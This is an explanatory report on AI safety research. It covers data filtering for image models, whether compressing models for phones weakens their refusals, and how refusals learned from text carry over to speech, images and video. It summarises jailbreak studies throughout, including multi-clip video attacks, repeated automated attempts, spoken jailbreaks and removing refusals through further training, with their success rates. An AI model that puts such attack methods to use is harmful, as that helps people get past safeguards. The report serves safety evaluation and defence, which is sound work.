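Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing pictures of children would work. Since they could not lawfully or ethically test with CSAM, they used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. They trained image models from scratch on two datasets, with and without the pictures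 that their best practical filter flagged as showing children, and asked human raters to judge the results.

They measured difficulty by the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

For example, 11 attempts are enough if the success rate is one in four. The filtered models never needed more than 12 attempts, only a few more than the unfiltered ones, although the children in their images looked several years older. The filter had missed an estimated 9,800 pictures in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger, enough for the models to learn from. A modest amount of further training then removed nearly all the remaining difficulty.

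Even a perfect filter on training data would not prevent all unwanted output. To simulate one, the researchers chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. None of the prompts they tried produced it. After they trained the model further on pictures of the character, it produced the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts, though that combination was not in its training images. Filtering therefore gives a hosted model some protection, because users need more attempts to get filtered content and the provider has more chances to notice them. It gives an open-weight model almost no protection against someone willing to train it further.

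Glasses are an imperfect substitute, because they appear so often on adult faces in training data that a model may transfer them unusually easily. However, the models tested were small and of an old design. Creţu and colleagues expect larger models to combine concepts more easily, and the model trained on the larger dataset did need fewer attempts. They tested only still images, so the results may not apply to voices or video.

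Filtering can also make a model less useful. The filter discarded about 27% of each dataset, including many pictures without children, and one of the filtered models became worse at drawing playgrounds. Removing more pictures can work better. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers removed every picture of a person from the training data. The researchers could not get the resulting model to draw people at all, but that also made it useless for most of what people want from an image generator.

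## How does a model fit on a phone, and does shrinking it weaken its safeguards?

While a model runs, its weights have to be in the phone's working memory, which the operating system and all open apps also use. Developers usually store a finished model with 16 bits per weight. At that precision, the largest Gemma 4 model takes up 64 gigabytes, while even an expensive phone usually has only 12 or 16 gigabytes of memory. To fit a model on a phone, developers reduce the number of weights, the number of bits per weight, or both. The model's ability to refuse harmful requests depends on the same weights as everything else it has learned, so either change could weaken it.

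### Fewer weights, fewer bits

*Distillation* trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model learns from the word that actually came next in a text and from the probabilities that the large model gave to many possible next words, so each example teaches it more. Google distilled its Gemma 3 models, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes similar first-stage training for the new ones. The small model learns to refuse requests only if the examples include requests that the large model refused, or if the developer gives it safety training of its own.

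Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. Four bits allow 16 values. Software typically divides the weights into small groups and spaces the 16 values evenly across each group's range. If the weights in a group run from −0.75 to 0.75, the permitted values are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.25. The software also has to store each group's range, which takes two 16-bit numbers. With 64 weights in a group, the average is

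4 + (2 × 16) ÷ 64 = 4.5 bits per weight

Rounding a finished model is quick. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that the 4-bit copies people run on phones and laptops often come from third parties who made them with a single command. *Quantization-aware training* takes more work, because the developer simulates the rounding during training so that the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the rounded model's errors. Google and Apple use this method for their phone models.

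The two smallest Gemma 4 models also save working memory with *per-layer embeddings*. Besides each token's usual embedding, E2B looks up a short extra list of numbers for each of its 35 layers. The sizes Google reports imply lists of about 256 numbers:

262,000 tokens × 35 layers × 256 numbers ≈ 2.3 billion weights

That is nearly half of the model, but for any one token the phone needs only 35 × 256 = 8,960 of these numbers. The full table can therefore stay in the phone's storage, which is slower than working memory but much larger.

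### The memory sum

Without the lookup tables, E2B has 2.3 billion weights:

2.3 billion weights × 2 bytes = 4.6 gigabytes

Google's mobile version mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights and takes 0.8 gigabytes:

0.8 billion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 2.3 billion weights ≈ 2.8 bits per weight

The table gives Google's figures for the weights needed to process text. The two larger models use a 4-bit format meant for computers.

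| Model | At 16 bits per weight | Compressed | Average bits per weight after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.6 GB | 0.8 GB | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.0 GB | 2.3 GB | 4.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 24.0 GB | 7.65 GB | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0 GB | 19.2 GB | 4.8 |

E2B needs another 50 megabytes to keep track of a 32,000-token text. The compressed sound encoder adds 87 megabytes, and the image encoder adds about 200 while it runs. This brings the total to about 1.1 gigabytes, close to the 1.3 that The Decoder reported for the model on a phone. Other versions are much larger. In April, Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) reported 4.2 gigabytes for E2B and 5.9 for E4B.

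Apple has put a much larger model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, on its most capable devices. It has 20 billion weights, most of them in alternative blocks called *experts*, and it uses only some of the experts at a time. Many server models select new experts for every token, so all the experts have to be in working memory. Apple keeps the full model in flash storage, which is too slow to supply new experts for every token. A small part of the model therefore selects a set of experts when a request arrives, and the phone copies them into working memory alongside the weights that every request uses. The model selects experts again from time to time as it generates its response.

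Between 1 and 4 billion weights are active depending on the task, with dictation and speech using 1 billion. Apple doesn't say how many bits each weight takes, but at 4 bits the whole model would need 10 gigabytes of storage, and the active weights would need 0.5 to 2 gigabytes of working memory. This design makes safety testing harder because two requests may run on different sets of weights. The model might refuse a request with 4 billion active weights but answer it with 1 billion. Apple's overview reports high accuracy after compression but gives no refusal rates for the different sizes or for the model before and after compression.

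### What phone models can do, and who has them

Google DeepMind says that E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, a model from 2025 with more than ten times as many effective weights. E2B scored higher than the older model on graduate-level science questions (43.4% versus 42.4%) and competition mathematics (37.5% versus 20.8%), but lower on a broad test of knowledge (60.0% versus 67.6%). Part of the gain comes from a mode in which Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, which takes extra time and battery power on a phone.

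Android Authority's *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone* (2026) reports that, without a connection, a Pixel 10 can hold a conversation, identify plants and landmarks in photographs, transcribe a lecture, and turn Wi-Fi on or off when told to. The models still make simple mistakes. In the April test, both previews of Gemini Nano 4 initially miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", though the larger one counted correctly when the tester capitalized the letter.

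Other small models are improving quickly too. Liquid AI released its LFM3 family on 27 October 2026. The text model has 1.7 billion weights and takes about 1 gigabyte at 4 bits. In the company's tests, it solved 43.4% of a set of real programming problems, while Gemma 4 E4B solved 0.5%. Larger models still did better on knowledge. Anyone can train an LFM3 model further on a single graphics processor, so it is easy to adapt, but its refusals are also easier to remove.

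Older on-device models are far more common than the newest ones. The 140 million devices with Gemini Nano that McCullough (2026) reported in *Gemma 4* in April all ran earlier versions. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* that in late August, Google listed only seven phones that supported Gemini Nano 4: the four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables. A setting that lets developers try the model reached the Pixel 11 in early November, according to 石井 (2026) in *Pixel 11「Gemini Nano 4（プレビュー）」ついに展開*.

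### Does rounding the weights weaken refusals?

There is some reason to expect that shrinking a model might weaken its safeguards. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) looked for weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat that matter more for refusals than for general ability. When they disabled fewer than 0.2% of the model's weights in a simulation, it failed to refuse about half of a set of plainly harmful requests, while its score on general questions fell only from 52.2% to 51.6%. A model can therefore lose many of its refusals while seeming as capable as before. But the researchers had selected those weights, around 13 million, for their effect on refusals. Quantization, which they did not test, changes nearly every weight slightly and does not target any in particular.

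Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most alarming figures on quantization itself in *Q-resafe*. They compressed Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with four methods and sent the compressed models harmful requests. Llama's attack success rate rose from 0.3% before compression to between 16.9% and 42.4% after compression to 4 bits, even when the methods used only harmless data. The quality of ordinary conversation hardly changed.

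Rounding explains only part of that increase. Three of the four methods also train the model further, which can itself weaken refusals. When Chen and colleagues used ten harmful examples for this training, the attack success rate rose to between 71% and 85%. The fourth method, AWQ, only rounds, using sample text to work out which weights to round most carefully. But the researchers tested AWQ while also changing how the software picks each token, a known way to get around refusals. With the same changes but no compression, Llama answered 18% to 30% of harmful requests. Relative to uncompressed models tested the same way, AWQ at 4 bits raised the attack success rate by 4.5 to 17.3 points in Llama and 5.7 to 7.5 points in Gemma.

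Even these smaller increases are hard to attribute to rounding alone. The 8-bit copies did almost as badly as the 4-bit ones, although 8-bit rounding errors are about 17 times smaller.

To isolate the effect of rounding, Kaya compared three models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights, with their 4-bit and 8-bit copies on the same prompts. Kaya fixed the two main tests in advance. The first supplied the opening words of a compliant answer and checked whether the model continued it. The second gave the model jailbreaks and let it begin its own answer.

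Results for the 4-bit copies varied by model. Qwen2.5-3B continued 24.2% of the harmful answers, up from 18.0%. Kaya's own reading of a sample suggested a larger rise, of about 19 points, but with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test, and neither did any 8-bit copy after correction for the number of comparisons.

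Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects, using six copies with the rounding errors shuffled or replaced with random noise. The effects varied by several points in both directions but averaged close to zero. When Kaya doubled the real rounding errors, the effect on refusals roughly doubled. The change therefore depends mainly on the pattern of errors, which differs from one quantized copy to another. The popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M did not significantly change the behaviour of Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B.

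This could explain why other audits disagree. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or a similar method, GPTQ. No Q4_K_M copy's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points, as judged by another model. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no significant change. The two studies used different software and prompts. A developer who tests the original model, or someone else's compressed copy, can't assume that the result applies to the copy on the phone.

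Rounding to fewer than 4 bits is riskier. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, attacks on AWQ copies succeeded 17.4% of the time at 4 bits, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2. Kadadekar also found larger losses in a 2-bit format than in Q4_K_M. The mobile version of E2B averages less than 3 bits, but these results come from models rounded after training. Quantization-aware training might preserve refusals much better, especially if the developer includes refusals in the training data. Kaya did not test it, and Chen and colleagues tested it only with their own small datasets.

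### Is it the rounding or the small size?

Small models may refuse less reliably even before compression. *MOMAT* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of Llama 2 on two lists of harmful requests, before and after quantization to 4-bit weights. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | List of requests | Original | Quantized | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | AdvBench | 28.1% | 32.5% | +4.4 |
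| Llama 2 13B | AdvBench | 9.0% | 8.3% | −0.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | MaliciousInstruct | 25.0% | 28.0% | +3.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | MaliciousInstruct | 21.0% | 19.0% | −2.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the smaller model is too small to absorb the rounding errors. But on AdvBench, the gap between the two original models is 19 points, more than four times the effect of quantization on the smaller one. On the second list, that gap is 4 points and the effect of quantization is 3. The second list has only 100 requests, so a rise of 3 points means three more harmful answers. Differences this small could be chance, since Kaya found that even 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions, without significantly changing the overall rate.

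How researchers run a test can affect the measured attack success rate more than model size or quantization does. Chen and colleagues measured a rate of 0.3% for the original Llama-2-7B-Chat on AdvBench, while Li and colleagues measured 28.1% for a Llama 2 model of the same size.

Other results suggest that rounding does less damage to larger models. In Kadadekar's audit, AWQ and GPTQ lowered the refusal rate by 62 to 68 points in Llama-3.2-1B, 21 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B, and 12 to 16 in Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B comes from a different developer, so size may not be the only cause. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports little change in two models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Four of five methods changed Gemma-7B's share of safe answers by less than one point, and AWQ lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share by 2.6 points. The fifth method, however,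 made nearly all of Gemma-7B's answers invalid.

In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) compressed a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, to about 1.1 bits per weight. It still refused 98% of directly harmful requests, the same as at 4 bits. At 1.1 bits, its weights take about 3.8 gigabytes, less than E2B's at 16 bits, so a large model with very few bits per weight might keep its refusals better than a small model with more. The large model would be slower, since the phone would have to process all 27 billion weights for every token. Refusals are only one kind of safeguard. About a quarter of the model's answers to open-ended questions contained stereotypes, according to an independent judge, and that share hardly changed between 4 bits and 1.1.

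Most of this evidence comes from old models, such as Llama 2 from 2023 and Gemma-7B and Llama 3.2 from 2024. The newest phone-sized model in these refusal tests, Qwen3-4B from 2025, showed no significant change. None of the studies compares the refusals of Gemini Nano 4 or Apple's models before and after compression, and outsiders would find that difficult because Google and Apple don't offer these models' weights for download.

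### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest precaution, which Kaya recommends, is to use 8 bits where memory allows, though this takes nearly twice as much memory as 4 bits. Developers who need fewer bits can retrain the compressed model, as Chen and colleagues propose in *Q-resafe*. They give the original and the quantized copy the same prompts, then train the copy to prefer the original's answers. They change only the weights that appear to matter most for safety, to preserve the copy's other abilities.

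Changing the top 60% of weights in a 4-bit copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced its attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8%. This took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor, a trivial amount of time for a developer. Changing only the top 20% took half an hour but left the rate at 13.9%. The repair can't make the compressed copy safer than the original model, and whoever makes the copy has to carry out the repair.

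Another version of Q-resafe needs no training. It keeps the weights that matter for safety at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4, which brought attack success rates back to within about one point of the original's. The cost depends on how many weights stay at 16 bits. If the paper's default share of 60% applies to this version, the average is

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

This takes nearly three times the memory of a plain 4-bit copy, which defeats much of the purpose of quantization. Protecting only 5% of the weights would bring the average to 4.6 bits per weight.

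A guard model can also run on the phone. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) paired a 4-bit Llama model of 1 billion weights with a guard model of the same size. A larger guard model rated 99% of the pair's answers to harmful requests safe, compared with 71% for the Llama model alone. But the pair needed twice the memory and 2.2 times the computation per token, and the user had to wait while the guard checked the whole answer.

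The same researchers, at Qualcomm, found a substitute that uses fewer resources, called a *soft prompt*. It is a list of about 100 learned embeddings that the software places before the user's request. They trained it to make the model alone behave like the model and guard together, giving its usual answer when the guard would have approved it and a standard refusal otherwise. One version of the training minimises the *total variation distance* between the model with the soft prompt and the model with the guard, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. If the distance is 0.05, their rates of unsafe answers can differ by at most 5 percentage points. This limit holds only for requests like those used to measure the distance, so it does not guarantee anything about new jailbreaks.

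The soft prompt added less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to computation. It raised the safety score by about 20% on one set of harmful requests but by only a little over 5% on a collection of jailbreaks. It also made the model less useful. On a phone, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 52.5% to between 45% and 49%, depending on the training method. The protection works only as long as the software keeps adding the soft prompt.

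Smaller filters can check the request before the model answers. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) mentions several designed for devices with little memory, including LiteLMGuard and compact versions of Meta's Llama Guard. The *MOMAT* detector, which has about 1 million weights, compares each request with a library of harmful and harmless examples. It reduced the attack success rate to zero on both lists of requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. But those lists are well known, and attackers can write new requests.

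The detector also needs more memory than its size suggests. It uses a separate model with 300 million weights to turn requests into embeddings, and the library that Li and colleagues used in their speed tests has 162,084 entries of 1,024 numbers each. At four bytes per number, the library alone takes about 0.66 gigabytes, nearly as much as the compressed E2B. Searching it took about 0.15 seconds per request on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Li and colleagues also report a much faster search, but that result comes from a simulation of a special memory chip.

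Several small checks can work better together than separately. Zhou and colleagues built a system that decides whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether it has enough evidence to answer, and whether to release the answer. When they stopped passing the evidence to the final check, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, even though every check was still running.

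## Does safety training done in text carry over to speech, images and video?

A model may refuse a typed request but answer the same request when it is spoken or shown in a video, even though the model's weights have not changed. When *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make multimodal models safer, the only public safety training datasets available contained text alone or text with images. A model trained on such data has to handle speech and video using refusals it learned from other kinds of input.

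### Two explanations of failure

Refusals may fail on spoken requests because the model represents speech and text too differently. Safety training teaches a model to refuse when its internal activations show certain patterns. A spoken request enters as sound embeddings, which may produce patterns unlike any that occurred during that training. The model may then understand the request well enough to answer it without identifying it as one to refuse.

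The other explanation is that the model represents speech and text too similarly. Developers train omni models to represent a spoken sentence and its written version in nearly the same way, so that what the model learned from text also applies to speech. Refusals then carry over, but so do the weaknesses of text. A jailbreak that works in writing also works when a program reads it aloud. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) named this effect in *The Alignment Curse*, where "alignment" refers to the match between media, not to the model's values.

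The two explanations predict different results. If speech is too different from text, plain harmful requests should succeed more often in speech than in text. If speech and text are very similar, plain harmful requests should succeed about equally often in both, and so should jailbreaks.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports evidence for each explanation in a different model. The researchers trained audio models further on harmless data, which can accidentally weaken refusals. In Audio Flamingo 3, harmless recordings weakened refusals but harmless text did not. The researchers attribute this to recordings falling in a region of the model's internal space that safety training hardly covered. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both kinds of data weakened refusals, text more than recordings. Speech and text apparently trigger the same refusals in that model, so damage from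 either affects both.

### A limit on how far speech and text can differ

Chen, Yu and colleagues put the second explanation in mathematical form. Take a set of spoken requests and their written versions. The model's internal numbers for the spoken ones follow one probability distribution, and those for the written ones follow another. *KL divergence* measures how far apart the two distributions are:

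KL divergence = average over spoken requests of log(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₂)

Here *p*₁ is the probability of a set of internal numbers given speech, and *p*₂ is its probability given text. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. If it is below *δ*, then for any behaviour, such as giving a harmful answer,

|chance in speech − chance in text| ≤ √(*δ* ÷ 2)

For any given internal numbers, the model has some probability, between 0 and 1, of showing the behaviour. The average probabilities over speech and over text therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, the measure that Alfarra and colleagues used for soft prompts. Pinsker's inequality completes the proof, because it limits that distance to at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

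Chen, Yu and colleagues estimated the divergence in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for three published jailbreak methods, using written prompts and the same prompts read aloud by a speech program. They also scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it complied with the harmful request. The table compares the limit with the measured change in the average score.

| Jailbreak method | *δ* | Limit, √(*δ* ÷ 2) | Harmfulness in text | Harmfulness in speech | Measured difference |
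|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| C | 3.33 | 1.29 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The limit for method A is tight, so a jailbreak that works in text has to work nearly as well in speech. For method C the limit is above 1, which gives no information because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. This happens whenever *δ* is 2 or more. But a large divergence doesn't imply a large change in behaviour. Method C lost only slightly more harmfulness in speech than method B, although its divergence was 15 times larger.

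The estimates are probably too low. The researchers compressed each representation to 15 numbers, then trained a classifier to tell speech from text. Compression can only remove differences between the distributions, so the true limits are likely looser than those in the table.

The same reasoning applies to refusals. If a model gives harmful answers to a share *ε* of written requests, the share for spoken ones is at most

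*ε* + √(*δ* ÷ 2)

With *ε* = 0.02 and *δ* = 0.02, the bound is 0.12. The guarantee is weak for a behaviour this rare, since it allows harmful answers to become six times as common. It also doesn't cover recordings that an attacker has altered to break the match between sound and text. Chen, Yu and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. The simplest case is a voice assistant that gives the language model only a transcript. If the transcript is accurate, the divergence is zero, and refusals and jailbreaks both carry over completely.

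In a second model, InteractiveOmni, speech and text matched poorly, with a divergence above 3 for all three methods. Its answers scored 0.68–0.94 for harmfulness in text but only 0.21–0.35 in speech. The model still answered more than 90% of the spoken jailbreaks without an explicit refusal, but the answers were less useful to an attacker, perhaps because it understood the recordings less well.

### Plain requests in speech

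Chen, Yu and colleagues also gave five models 100 harmful requests in text and speech, without any jailbreak. On average, the answers were about as harmful in speech (0.05) as in text (0.04), although the share without an explicit refusal rose from 10% in text to 26% in speech.

The two measures disagree because the first counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry", as a success for the attacker, even if the model misheard the request, changed the subject or declined in unusual words. The second gives such answers a score near zero. If 26 of 100 answers contained no refusal phrase, but only five were fully harmful and the other 21 were useless, the average harmfulness would be 0.05. In OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio, the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose from 10% to 27%, while harmfulness fell from 0.06 to 0.04.

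These five models therefore gave little more harmful help in speech than in text. Other models have done much worse. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 audio models on 246 harmful requests, both in writing and in a synthetic voice. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a request counted as successful if its answer was rated 4 or 5. Plain requests succeeded 17.0% of the time in text and 21.5% in speech.

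Most of that gap comes from one model, LLaMA-Omni, which gave harmful answers to 9.6% of written requests and 58.9% of spoken ones. Across the other 11 models, the average gap is about one percentage point or less. Qwen2-Audio, which also takes in sound through an encoder, had nearly equal rates of 6.9% and 7.3%.

Peng and colleagues compared how these two models represent requests internally. In LLaMA-Omni, harmless and harmful requests were well separated when written but fell into a single cluster when spoken. Qwen2-Audio kept them apart in speech as well. This fits the explanation that refusals fail when speech takes a form that safety training did not cover.

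A third model, GLM-4-Voice, turns sound into tokens from a fixed list. It answered 18.7% of harmful requests in text and 19.5% in speech. Peng and colleagues consider this design the most promising route to refusals that work in both media, but Qwen2-Audio's results suggest that an encoder can work just as well with the right training. Although GLM-4-Voice's two rates were nearly equal, it answered more than twice as many harmful requests as Qwen2-Audio.

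The speaker's voice made little difference on average, with success rates between 21% and 25% across male and female voices, four English accents, several speech programs and recordings of six people. Individual models varied more. Spirit LM's rate rose from 27% with an American accent to about 40% with British, Indian and Australian ones, while SALMONN's fell from 39% to 19% with a British accent.

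Jailbreaks were far more effective than a change of voice. The strongest of the eight methods succeeded on 96.2% of requests on average. Such figures need care, because several methods made many attempts at each request and counted as successful if any attempt worked. With 40 independent attempts, a 5% chance of success each time becomes

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

An attacker who can keep trying does have that advantage, but the figure doesn't mean that the model usually complies, and it can't be compared directly with the rate for a single plain request.

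### The same words in another medium, and media combined

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested in *MUSE* whether changing the medium is enough to get past a refusal. They gave six models 200 harmful requests, with the same wording in text, images, speech and video, using every medium each model accepts. Nearly all the refusal rates were between 90% and 99%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, refused 92% of the requests as text, 94% as images, 93% as speech and 90% to 91% as video.

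GPT-4o was the one clear exception, refusing 96% of requests given as text and 71% of those given as images. But as with the spoken requests, the lower refusal rate did not mean more harmful answers. None of its valid answers to the images fully gave the harmful help requested. Some of its other responses were empty or unusable, and Wang and colleagues did not count these as refusals.

They also tested conversations in which an automated attacker had up to ten attempts, and compared text-only attacks with ones that switched media between turns. Switching did not reliably increase success in any of the 24 comparisons, and it reduced success in six. Repeated attempts made much more difference. One text-only method obtained full compliance in 75% of runs on average, compared with 3.1% for a single plain request. The 75% average depends on a judge model that tended to overstate compliance. When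 people checked a sample of the answers it had marked as fully compliant, they found that only 58% were.

Pan and colleagues' results were less reassuring. They tested 11 omni models on 972 harmful requests, each presented in 24 forms, for a total of 23,328 test cases. Some forms used one medium, and others combined text with pictures, video or speech. A model that misunderstands a request may seem safe, so they first asked each model to describe the input and counted only the cases it had understood. For example, if a model understands 50 of 100 requests and gives harmful answers to 20 of those, its rate of harmful answers is 40%, not 20%.

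| Model | One medium | Two media | Sound, picture or video, and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9% | 25.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| Average of all 11 | 16.4% | 30.7% | 37.1% |

On average, harmful answers were more than twice as common when a request combined sound, text, and a picture or video as when it used one medium. The newer Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to these combined requests more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

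Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference in results. The number of media doesn't explain it either, since the MUSE videos combined pictures and speech. A likelier reason is that in MUSE the model could read or hear the full request in words, while in Omni-SafetyBench it often had to combine what it read with what it saw or heard to recognise the request as harmful. The studies also used different requests and judges. Together, they suggest that refusals carry over well when only the medium changes, but less well when the meaning is spread across several media.

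### Video as a special case

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, built MCV SafetyBench, a dataset of 2,920 videos, two for each of 1,460 harmful requests. A full video lasts eight seconds and has four clips showing different scenes related to the request. The researchers tested eight open-weight models with one to four of the clips and counted only answers with the highest harmfulness rating.

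When the request came as text alongside the video, the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one clip to 65% with four. The rise was larger for requests about illegal activity, from 43% to 63%, and for hate speech, from 23% to 41%. When the request was inside the video, the average rose only from 67% to 70%.

These rates are far above those in the other benchmarks, partly because the videos were designed to weaken refusals. The choice of requests may also raise them, since about a third concern political lobbying or legal, financial or medical advice, and a model can often answer these without hurting anyone. The comparisons between conditions are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

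In one comparison, attacks on four of the models succeeded 67% of the time when the models received videos and 47% of the time when they received frames from those videos as separate images. The content was nearly the same, so the models' refusals seem to depend on the format. This supports the explanation that safety training has covered images better than video.

Kang and colleagues also argue that the variety of scenes weakens refusals. The models' internal numbers did move toward those for harmless videos as the number of clips rose. When the researchers repeated one clip up to four times, the attack's success rate fell to 48%. But a single clip shown once, which also has no variety, had succeeded 64% of the time. Repetition may have made the models more cautious, so this test does not separate the effect of repetition from that of reduced variety.

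Refusals can also fail to carry over from text output to other kinds of output. *UniSAFE* (2026) reports testing 15 models that can produce both images and text on 6,802 cases. Nearly all were considerably more likely to produce unsafe material when asked for an image than when asked for text. The models, including the two commercial ones, were especially prone to unsafe output when tasks combined several images or ran over several turns.

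### What the evidence leaves out

There is still little research on audio and video. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses. Of these, 58 involved images or video, but only nine involved audio and only four dealt specifically with video.

The rates may also not hold for the leading models of late 2026, because the models tested are older. The newest model in these audio, video and combined benchmarks is Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, which MUSE could test only on text and images. Most of the models that accept sound came out earlier.

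Developers' own reports can leave similar gaps. Google DeepMind's safety findings for Gemma 4 cover text and image prompts but not spoken ones, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* has no separate findings for video. The report describes improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, and few unjustified refusals, but gives no rates. The image results may be some guide to video, because the model receives video as still pictures. However, the models Kang and colleagues tested handled frames differently when they were presented as video.

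### Training on more kinds of media

Pan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether text training carries over. They took MiniCPM-o 2.6, one of the weaker models in their benchmark, and gave separate copies further safety training on different datasets. The table shows how often the original and two of these copies gave harmful answers to requests they understood.

| Added safety training | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
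|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Text only | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| Images and text | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |

Safety training on text alone reduced harmful answers to requests in every form, so some of its effect carries over. The reduction was nearly two thirds for text requests but only a third to a half for the other forms. Adding images to the training data reduced harmful answers much more, even for spoken requests, although the data contained no speech. The model may have learned to look for harm outside the text, or it may have become more ready to refuse in general.

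Developers can also convert their training examples into media the examples don't cover. Pan and colleagues converted a text dataset and an image dataset into speech and combinations of media, then trained copies of the model on each version. Training on the same form used in the test helped slightly, but it helped least with requests that combined an image, speech and text. More examples in the right form may therefore not be enough if the model has trouble interpreting the combination.

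General ability fell slightly. Accuracy on a test of understanding sound and pictures dropped from 44.8% to between 42.6% and 44.0%, depending on the dataset. That test does not measure *needless refusals*, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A developer has to test for those separately, with harmless requests in each medium.

An easier option is to add an instruction telling the model to reject malicious input. Peng and colleagues tested three such instructions on their 12 audio models. The most effective reduced the average success rate from 53.7% to 34.1% across plain requests and jailbreaks. It also reduced accuracy on spoken general-knowledge questions by up to 6.3%, the largest loss among the defences they tested.

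The models handled images more safely than video, so Kang and colleagues had each model judge whether one randomly chosen frame was safe before answering. The average attack success rate fell from 67% to 17%, though the rate with the check ranged from under 1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 34% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The test used only harmful videos, so a check that rejected every video would have scored even better. One frame was often enough because every clip related to the harmful request. In an hour of video sampled once a second, a single harmful frame would have a 1 in 3,600 chance of being checked.

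Separate guard models have similar difficulties. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Omni-UBench* that these models miss harm spread across more than one medium and flag harmless requests because of their wording.

### Strengthening refusals inside the model

Another defence acts on the model's internal numbers while it works. Researchers first compare the numbers at one layer when the model refuses with those when it complies:

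refusal direction = average when refusing − average when complying

Adding a multiple of a "refusal direction" to a model's internal activations makes the model more likely to refuse. Researchers can calculate this direction from text alone, and *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that it also works for images and video. How well it works varies between models and layers, and it can cause needless refusals.

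If different media score differently along the refusal direction, a model can refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 3, and that harmless text scores 1 and harmful text 5. If pictures score 2.5 points higher than comparable text, a harmless picture scores 3.5 and the model refuses it. If they score 2.5 points lower, a harmful picture scores 2.5 and the model answers it.

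The paper's method, MARS, first corrects for the average shift between media. It then adjusts how strongly it pushes each input toward refusal, within a set limit, and chooses the layer where the push works best. It needs no further training and no multimodal examples of harm. In the paper's tests, it matched or outperformed defences that require training, with very little extra computation.

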